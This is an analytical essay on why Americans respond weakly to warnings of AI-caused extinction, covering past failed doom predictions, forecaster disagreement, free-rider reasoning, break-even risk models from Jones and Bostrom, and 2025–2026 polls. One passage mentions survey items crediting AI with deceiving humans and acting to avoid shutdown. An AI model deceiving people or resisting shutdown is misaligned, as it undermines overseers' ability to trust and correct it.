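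Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that extinction was too abstract and too frightening to hold the public's attention. Events in September seem to have weakened that part of their case, because extinction plainly held attention for some weeks. Their claim about mobilization has held up better. SmarterArticles describes a typical reader who saw the warning, mentioned it to whoever was in the room, and quite possibly opened a chatbot within the hour to summarize a document. Eight weeks after the resignation, hardly anyone seems to have voted on the issue.

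## Why one person may reasonably discount the warning or leave action to others

People who ignored the September warnings when they voted may have had good reasons. Some may think the danger is exaggerated. Others may believe the warnings but think nothing they do would make a difference. Either reason alone is enough to justify not acting.

The argument for discounting the warning goes like this:

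1. Earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilization failed.
2. Experts disagree widely about the danger from AI.
3. Some of the people who warn about it stand to gain.
4. So someone who can't check the warning herself should give it much less weight than the people issuing it do.

### A century of failed predictions

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes the historical case for discounting the warning. He traces popular fear of technological doom to the First World War, after which the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and Europe recovered. Later generations expected lethal fallout across the planet, mass starvation in the 1970s, and the exhaustion of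 metals and fuels. Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years. In his view, AI fits the pattern because activists leap from saying a catastrophe is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon.

This record includes both failed and untested predictions. Baldwin's failed, and so did Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of famine and collapse. But nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Nobody has built superintelligence either, so the claim that it would kill everyone is also untested. In late spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds it.

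Palladium argues that nuclear winter models have predicted poorly. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 disappeared sooner than the models implied. The wildfire evidence is more mixed. A 2019 study in *Science* by Yu and colleagues found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the plume from 12 to 23 kilometers, the mechanism nuclear winter depends on, though the smoke lasted about 40% less time than a standard model predicted. The theory has not been refuted, but scientists still dispute how much soot burning cities would produce. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

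The essay is right that mainstream climate science doesn't predict an uninhabitable planet, but climate scientists' own forecasts have mostly been accurate. In 2020, Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 old projections of global temperature, and 14 matched later warming once they corrected for actual emissions. Most of the failed predictions Landau-Taylor lists here came from activists, reporters and novelists, so they are weak evidence about the reliability of specialists.

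People also prevented some disasters by taking the warnings seriously. Landau-Taylor himself notes that most wealthy countries mandated pollution controls in the 1970s. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards.

### What survivors can learn from the record

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence about the risk of extinction. One reply to the historical argument is that it seems not to be, because nobody could ever have observed a correct prediction of extinction. John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is at least some evidence that the danger was small.

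In any case, the reply covers only a little of the record of failed predictions, because a famine in the 1970s or a flooded city would have left plenty of witnesses. These failures are evidence of how reliably people forecast disaster, which matters a lot to listeners who can't judge the argument for themselves.

Suppose Joan would think some danger had a 1% chance of being real if nobody had mentioned it, and that experts warn of 90% of real dangers. If they also warn of 30% of imaginary ones, their warning should raise her estimate to about 3%. If they warn of 80% of imaginary ones, it should raise her estimate only to about 1.1%. A history of false alarms can therefore make a warning almost worthless, but it doesn't justify an estimate below the 1% she started with. To go lower, she needs some reason to think the danger itself is unlikely.

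Joan should also ask whose track record she is relying on. Ehrlich helped spread fears of both overpopulation and nuclear winter, but the people who warn about AI are mostly a different group. When forecasters have recently been wrong about the speed of AI progress, they have underestimated it rather than exaggerated it.

### Experts who disagree

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 specialists and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3%.

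The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other.

The track records of the specialists and superforecasters don't settle who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. This counts somewhat in the specialists' favor. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and participants' accuracy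 had no clear relationship to how much long-run risk they saw. Someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve can still be right that it won't kill everyone.

By 2026, forecasts depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel surveyed between May 19 and June 10 estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate among experts for this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The chance of extinction must be lower, since most people would survive many of these catastrophes.

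Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. Experts put the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. The general public put it at 35%, so ordinary people already discount this danger more than either group does.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) says he thinks the more frightening forecasts are irresponsible. He accepts that AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians, but denies that this shows it can invent new theories or keep improving itself without human direction. He compares such self-improvement to building a living cell, where chemists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This is a fair objection to a runaway "intelligence explosion",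 but it is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because a system could be very dangerous without being able to invent new theories. The results he discusses include a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so AI already looks like more than a capable assistant.

Surveys of larger groups show just as much disagreement. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that even the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international panel of experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant at least around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so many of these catastrophes could be purely financial.

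Disagreement is a reason to be unsure, but a poor reason to assume the risk is negligible. If Joan thinks the worried group and the skeptics are equally likely to be right, her own estimate should be about 10%. To get it below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure of the skeptics. But this averaging gives the most extreme forecasters a lot of influence. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.9% in the list compiled by Grey and Segerie. Giving him even a tenth of the weight would add ten percentage points to her estimate. She has to decide which forecasters deserve any weight, and their motives are one thing to consider.

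### Warnings from people who stand to gain

Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were best placed to gain power and wealth through AI, and that the regulations these leaders proposed would entrench that power. They advised readers to be wary of people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

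This is a good reason to distrust an executive's word, but many of the people who give the warning have much less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Presumably few of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey were running AI companies. Academics may enjoy the attention an alarming forecast brings, but their incentives are much weaker than those of someone selling the product. Investors also have a financial reason to reassure the public, since they lose money if frightened people demand a halt. If Joan ignored everyone with a financial stake on either side, she would still hear a serious warning.

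The three premises together could justify lowering her estimate from 5% to 1%, or even to the superforecasters' 0.4%, but not to anywhere near the one in a billion that her colleague Carl believes. At 1%, the expected number of deaths is still 80 million, so someone who cares about other people needs a further reason to do nothing.

### Why it may not pay to find out

A person may accept that the warning could be true and still reasonably leave action to others. If her own effort is very unlikely to change the outcome, and she will benefit from other people's efforts whether or not she helps, she does better by not taking part.

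The economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to political knowledge in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). If Joan spends an evening reading about cars, she can use what she learns to choose her own car, but reading about AI policy gives her almost no influence over a government that millions of other people choose. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Choosing not to study a public question for this reason is called rational ignorance. Downs expected sensible voters to rely on information they could get with little effort, such as headlines and party labels.

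Rational ignorance would explain why small changes in question wording change poll results on extinction so much, since many respondents have never had a reason to work out a view. Their ignorance doesn't make them apathetic if they would gain little by learning more.

People can now get information with little effort by asking a chatbot. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models have probably absorbed published surveys of experts, so their answers aren't independent judgments. Someone who asks a chatbot or two could easily conclude that experts agree on 10%, when experts' answers vary very widely.

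Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, offers further but imperfect evidence that people who know more about AI worry more about it. The survey tested people on what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 79% thought that potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things are likely to be worried, so the test partly measured the worry that its scores seem to explain.

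### What a Saturday of campaigning is worth

Mancur Olson extended the argument from learning to acting in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a treaty prevented extinction, it would protect Joan whether or not she had campaigned for it. Everyone can reason this way, so a large group may fail to organize even when all its members want the same thing. Olson thought such groups needed either compulsion or some reward that only members receive, such as cheap insurance. Small groups organize more easily, because one member's share of the benefit can outweigh the whole burden of acting alone.

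AI politics fits this pattern fairly well. A few investors with fortunes at stake could fund a large political network, while marches on behalf of everyone alive have stayed small. Residents of a small town opposing a data center also have a more concentrated interest than the world's population does.

Whether campaigning is worthwhile for one person depends on whose lives she counts. Suppose that a day of campaigning costs Joan $200 in lost wages and train fares. The campaign needs ten million such days and has a 1% chance of winning a treaty that would halve her 5% risk of extinction. Together, the days reduce the risk by 0.025 percentage points, so each day reduces it by 2.5 chances in 100 billion. Joan values her own life at $10 million and a stranger's at $1 million.

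| Whose lives Joan counts | Value of her day | Worth $200? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only her own | One fortieth of a cent | No |
| 50,000 strangers in her town | $1.25 | No |
| 340 million Americans | $8,500 | Yes |
| Eight billion people | $200,000 | Yes |

Someone who cares only about herself should stay at home. But a day spent helping the cause saves a fifth of a life on average, so if she cares about everyone, the benefit is a thousand times what she gives up. With eight billion lives at stake, the day is worthwhile as long as she values a stranger's life at more than a ten-thousandth of her own. Olson's argument works against a cause that needs millions of helpers because each one contributes so little, but the number of people who benefit from preventing extinction is large enough to make up for that.

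The 1% is a guess, and Joan could reasonably dispute it. The campaign might have no effect, or it might backfire by handing the lead to a less careful company. If she thinks it is as likely to do harm as good, she would expect no net benefit from giving it a day, however much she cares.

She may also be able to do more good another way. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its most effective ones save a life for very roughly $5,000, so $200 would save about a twenty-fifth of a life. That is a fifth of what her Saturday would be expected to save on these numbers, but it is far more certain. If the campaign's chance of success were 0.1% instead of 1%, giving the money to prevent malaria would be the better choice, though this is a good reason to skip the campaign only if she actually gives the money.

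### Why people vote and march on other issues

If people acted only when it paid them personally, hardly anyone would vote, yet more than 150 million Americans did so in the 2024 presidential election. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook suggested in 1968 that people also get something from the act of voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing their duty. In the notation used earlier, an act is then worthwhile when

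*p* × *r* × *V* + *D* > *c*

where *D* is the value of taking part, whatever the outcome. Social pressure can make *D* surprisingly large. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some households a letter promising to tell their neighbors who had voted. Turnout was 38% in those households and 30% in households that received no letter.

Marchers often get company, approval and a sense of belonging too. Many successful movements recruited people through churches, unions and student groups they already belonged to, where friends would notice if they didn't turn up. The campaign against extinction from AI has few such groups, so Joan would probably have to go alone and explain herself afterwards. This may explain the small marches better than selfishness does, since the huge 1982 protest against nuclear weapons faced the same free-rider problem.

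Organizers could find out how many people are leaving the work to others and how many would join if they expected a crowd. They could ask people to sign a pledge to march that takes effect only if 100,000 others sign. Someone who wants to free-ride would refuse, while someone who is afraid of wasting a Saturday or looking foolish might sign.

A more basic problem with voting on AI is that even a voter with a strong sense of duty may not know which way to vote. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

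### Whether people think anyone can stop it

Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does should set *r* at zero, and then the number of lives she counts makes no difference. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed and 23% expected it to be prevented. The 23% includes people who think the technology will fall short, so the share who expect governments to stop it must be smaller.

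In the same survey, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. At least 31% therefore held this view and also expected development to happen. They may not all be resigned, because some may expect companies to build it carefully. Others may expect it without thinking it inevitable. Joan, for example, might expect companies to build superintelligence because so few people are trying to stop them.

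High scorers on the knowledge test were more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% versus 54%). If learning about AI causes both worry and resignation, a campaign to educate the public could frighten people without getting them to act.

No pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they personally could affect the course of AI. The closest evidence comes from the study by Coleman and colleagues, in which people gave typical citizens a low rating compared with governments. That rating could reflect helplessness or a belief that the job is the government's.

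Governments can intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's expert panel had just estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The increase came entirely from Democrats, whose distrust rose from 54% to 74% while that of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Between the two surveys, a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. Because these doubts shifted with the party in power, they look more like distrust of a particular administration than a belief that nobody can control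 AI.

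## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

Someone who believes the warnings, and thinks a government could act on them, may still want AI companies to carry on, because AI could make people much richer and might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. According to the trade-off thesis, this is why opposition to AI is so weak. Economic models can help test whether the benefits could be large enough to justify a serious risk of extinction, and polls whether the public is accepting the risk in exchange for those benefits.

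### Break-even risk

The break-even risk is the highest probability of extinction at which a given benefit from AI would still be worth accepting. Let *V*₀ be the value of life without AI and *V*₁ its value with AI if all goes well, and count extinction as zero. A person who accepts AI gets *V*₁ with probability 1 − *p* and nothing with probability *p*, so the gamble pays when

(1 − *p*) × *V*₁ > *V*₀, or *p* < 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁

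If AI made life a quarter better, the break-even risk would be 20%. If it made life twice as good, it would be 50%.

Putting numbers on *V*₀ and *V*₁ requires a common unit, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a year's consumption in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He starts from the fact that Americans typically value the life of a 40-year-old, with perhaps 40 years left, at about $10 million. That comes to $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years' consumption.

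The value of a year to someone ten times richer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. A tenfold increase then raises the value of a year from 6 to 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%.

Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a curvature of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the one before, and a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year is therefore worth 6 today and 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, so the break-even risk is 13%. Since the value never reaches 7, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of no more than 1/7, or about 14%.

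| What AI brings | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, curvature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold consumption | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited consumption | Anything short of certain extinction | 14% |
| Doubled lifespan | 50% | 50% |
| Tenfold consumption and doubled lifespan | 64% | 57% |

Longer life changes the answer more than wealth does because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. A third car adds less to a person's life than the first, but a healthy year at 90 could be worth about as much as one at 50. At curvature 2, the average American already gets six-sevenths of the most value a year can offer. More money can add at most the missing seventh to each year, while every extra year of life adds another six-sevenths.

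The benefits of AI don't have to be spectacular to justify the risk for someone with moderate fears. Joan puts the risk at 5%, so AI would be worth it to her if it made life just over 5% better. If she has 40 years left, about two more years of life would be enough. A permanent 46% rise in her consumption would also be enough, if her utility function has a curvature of 2.

The risk is much harder to justify for the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction. If they meant a chance above 50%, no amount of money could justify that risk at curvature 2, and AI would have to more than double their remaining lifespan to do so. Some of them may expect that, but it seems unlikely that many do.

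### Growth and longer life in Jones's models

Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years' consumption. If the annual risk is 1% and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, 10% exceeds 6%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten.

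Under logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three chance of extinction. At curvature 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the comparison is 10% against 12%, so they shouldn't start.

Under logarithmic utility, Jones's model implies using AI for 40 years if the annual extinction risk is 1%, and not at all if it is 2%. Jones chose these figures purely for illustration, and nobody knows the annual risk well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

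In a more detailed model, people face all of the extinction risk at once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited immediately, and life expectancy either stays the same or doubles. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, so later years count for less.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Unlimited consumption and doubled life expectancy |
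| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Several of these break-even risks are lower than the simple arithmetic suggests. At curvature 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of 7.1%, half the earlier 1/7, because ordinary growth would provide half the gain anyway. Doubling life expectancy justifies much less than 50%, because the extra century comes late and Jones discounts it.

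The near-logarithmic results are the most favorable to AI, but they are hard to take seriously. Fully logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and economists often assume a higher curvature. At a curvature of 2 or 3, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine. Joan's 5% is almost exactly the break-even risk for 10% growth at curvature 2, so her decision would depend on whether she expected AI to also lengthen lives.

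Jones thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10% would surely reduce mortality too. It probably would, but halving the death rate at every age is a lot to expect. If AI had only a one-in-five chance of doubling lifespans and did nothing else, the simple formula would give a break-even risk of 17% instead of 50%.

### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a bolder case for accepting the danger, although his earlier work did much to spread fear of it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He finds this comparison more apt than Russian roulette, which critics often use, because a person playing Russian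 roulette could put down the gun and live.

In the simplest version of the argument, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give them roughly 1,400 more years on average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence causes extinction, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *p* below 97%.

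The 97% figure is the break-even risk, at which superintelligence would no longer raise life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend running such a risk. The figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people discounted the future by 3% a year, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years, because most of those years lie centuries away.

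His more realistic models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, and that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 84%, a relative improvement of 5%, which outweighs the loss of the 2.5% of people who die before they can benefit. After three years, waiting another year would raise the chance only from 89.8% to 91.8%. This 2.3% improvement no longer makes up for the deaths, so the best delay is about three years.

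Bostrom finds that the best delay before launching AI is usually a few years at most. If the initial risk is low, it is generally best to launch at once. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. It is also longer if the future is discounted by 3% a year, and shorter if life would be better after the launch. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch.

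He concludes that, for many settings, developers should move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits the rush to build very capable AI better than it fits the pause that follows. But the pause may be hard to achieve, because the first company to reach such AI would have to stop just when its product was most valuable and competitors were close behind.

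In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic accepted the arithmetic but thought it had almost no relevance to policy, because people want more than extra years for themselves. They also want to live in a world they understand, and they want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom replied that he wasn't claiming his framework was the correct one, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately for that reason.

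That defense is fair, but it limits what the paper can justify. A grandmother with ten years left might gain more expected years from an early launch than anyone else in her family. But if she would gladly give up those ten years to protect her grandchildren, counting her own years is very little help in deciding what to do.

### Future generations and the option of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets future generations aside. In his preface to the forum version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to cover them but the text was already too long. Extinction would deprive future generations of everything, but whether counting them would drastically lower the break-even risk depends on what would happen if people didn't launch AI now.

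Suppose that AI would double everyone's lifespan, and that 99 more generations as large as this one will follow. Let each generation's life be worth 1 without AI and 2 with it. If the alternative is never to build AI, the total is 100 without AI and 200 with it. The break-even risk is still 50%, because counting future generations increases the loss from extinction and the gain from AI by the same factor.

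Now suppose that this generation could wait and leave a safe version to the next. Waiting would be worth 1 + 99 × 2 = 199. Launching now would be worth 200 if it succeeded, so the break-even risk falls to 0.5%. Future generations would get the benefit either way, so taking the risk would lengthen only the lives of people alive today. This is a reason for long delays if delay makes AI safer, and Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003.

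Jones's results follow the same logic. When he puts more weight on the future and AI brings only wealth, the break-even risk falls toward zero, because ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway. When AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises above 90%, because people in the model can't live longer any other way. Part of that rise occurs because, oddly, lower mortality in the model makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk.

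Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until it is as safe as anyone can make it. Tom Houlden added the option to pause to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). His code at first missed some of the best choices. His corrected results, from August 2025, include cases where pausing is optimal.

Waiting is also dangerous, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity before AI could help prevent it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier timing model, weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. It finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. This is worrying if such people run the AI companies.

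### Consent and unequal gains

Nobody can opt out of extinction the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he left the company in September. His complaint would have force even if the gamble were good on average, because most of the people at risk have had no say in it.

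Consent matters more when people would choose differently. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, the break-even risk would be 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60 years left. A 40% risk would therefore be a good bet for the older person and a bad one for the younger person. No single decision could suit both, though a vote would at least give each a say.

Bostrom could reply that delay also happens without everyone's consent, and that people with cancer will die because of it. The strength of this reply depends on whether killing someone is worse than failing to cure them. Most people seem to think it is. We don't let doctors test a promising drug on unwilling patients, even when doing so would save more people than it killed.

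The break-even formula also assumes that people share the benefits. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes polling in which Americans doubted that everyone would benefit. High earners and technology giants seemed likely to gain, while low-paid workers were at risk. If a tenth of the population got unlimited wealth and the rest got nothing, the average value of a year would rise only from 6 to 6.1 at curvature 2. The break-even risk for the whole population would fall from 14% to 1.6%, and for the nine in ten who gained nothing it would be zero.

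Poorer people have more to gain from AI if the wealth reaches them, though they may be the least likely to receive it. On the same assumptions, unlimited consumption would justify a 29% extinction risk for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, but only 7% for someone who consumes twice as much. So people could reasonably disagree about AI even if they agreed on the risk.

### What prevention is worth

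A high break-even risk can justify going ahead with AI instead of giving it up, but it can't justify neglecting cheap ways to make AI safer. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery would still pay for a better surgeon. Large benefits make prevention more valuable, because cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 1% of *V*₁. People who expect AI to bring a wonderful future should therefore be especially willing to pay to reduce the risk.

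In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) again values a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, at least 1% of GDP is worth spending even without counting the benefit to future generations.

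Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison is imperfect because the virus was already killing people and governments knew some ways to slow it. It is much less clear what an extra $300 billion a year, about 1% of American GDP, would buy in AI safety.

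Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make the same kind of argument about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more on prevention than they do now. Many people who want more prevention appeal instead to longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument implies governments should reduce existential risk even if it requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government can't ask of its voters.

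A rough calculation shows that reducing extinction risk can be worth the cost even without counting future generations. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. A program that lowered the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $340 billion to Americans alone. If it cost a tenth of that, it would easily pass the cost-benefit test that agencies apply to road safety. But it is hard to know whether a program would lower the risk by that much, since nobody can count the extinctions it prevents.

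By this standard, the $60 a year that Joan would pay to halve her 5% risk looks very low. If her life is valued at $10 million, removing 2.5 percentage points of risk is worth $250,000 to her, or $12,500 a year over two decades. She may not be able to afford that, and much of the risk might come after her death. But even a tenth of that, $1,250 a year, would be about 20 times what she offered. The benefits of AI can't explain the gap, because the program would make AI safer without taking any of them away. Either she doubts that the program would work, or she is less sure of the 5% than she sounds, or her response is weaker than her beliefs warrant.

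### Whether the public is making this trade

Most Americans are not content for AI companies to continue at about the current pace, which suggests that they aren't accepting the danger for the sake of the benefits. In a late September Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% of people chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

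*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll from the same month in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that found similar results nine months before Coxon resigned.

| Poll | Want more caution | Content with the pace, or want it faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 80% favor careful development | 20% prefer rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China |
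| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% say AI is advancing too quickly | 23% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 48% want a pause | 31% want development to continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 77% want companies to stop or slow down | At most 23% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 35% |

Public First's question comes closest to testing the trade-off directly, because each answer included a reason. The Express Tribune reports that 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Landymore adds that 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters chose to continue.

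So at most 31% of Americans were knowingly accepting a danger for the sake of the benefits. The true share is probably lower, because 22% of the sample saw little or no risk, and many of them presumably wanted AI development to continue without believing they were accepting a danger. The trade-off thesis may well describe a sizable minority, but it can't explain why the much larger group who want AI to slow down do so little to slow it.

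A defender of the thesis could reply that most people want AI to slow down, not stop, and that this is also a trade-off. CBS News found this preference in September, along with optimism about what AI could do for science. The timing models support something similar when waiting makes AI safer, so the public's stated view seems reasonable. But if people want a slower pace and aren't getting it, weighing the risks and benefits reasonably should lead to more opposition, unless something else holds them back.

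Support for safety rules is higher still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% backed safety standards even if they slow AI, more than nine times the share who opposed them. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered, and having no regulation always lost. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac doesn't, and its poll also found strong support.

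People also seem to value safety more than what they might lose from a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Eight in ten said so of keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected the reverse. Most of that 53% are unlikely to be risking extinction for everyday benefits, though some may still hope for a cure for cancer.

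The obvious weakness of these answers is that respondents didn't have to give anything up. The phrase "even if it slows AI development" doesn't mention losses such as a drug that arrives ten years late, and many people might welcome slower AI because they fear for their jobs. Mentioning the benefits may change the answers. In the autumn 2025 survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. Public First, which set the benefits against the risks, found only 48% for a pause. The polls differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to mentioning the benefits, but the gap is in the direction that the trade-off thesis predicts.

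A better test would be to ask people to choose between superintelligence in five years with a 5% risk of extinction and superintelligence in fifteen years with a 1% risk, and to tell half of them that new cancer treatments would arrive at the same time as superintelligence. If that half were much less willing to wait, many people would be weighing the benefits, as the thesis claims. No published poll seems to have done this.

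Comparing age groups is a rougher test. If people were counting on AI to extend their lives, older people should be in the greatest hurry, because they have the least time to wait. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Older people may not expect AI to help them live longer, but then they aren't accepting the risk for the one benefit that could justify a large risk.

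## Why governments, companies and investors have responded as they have

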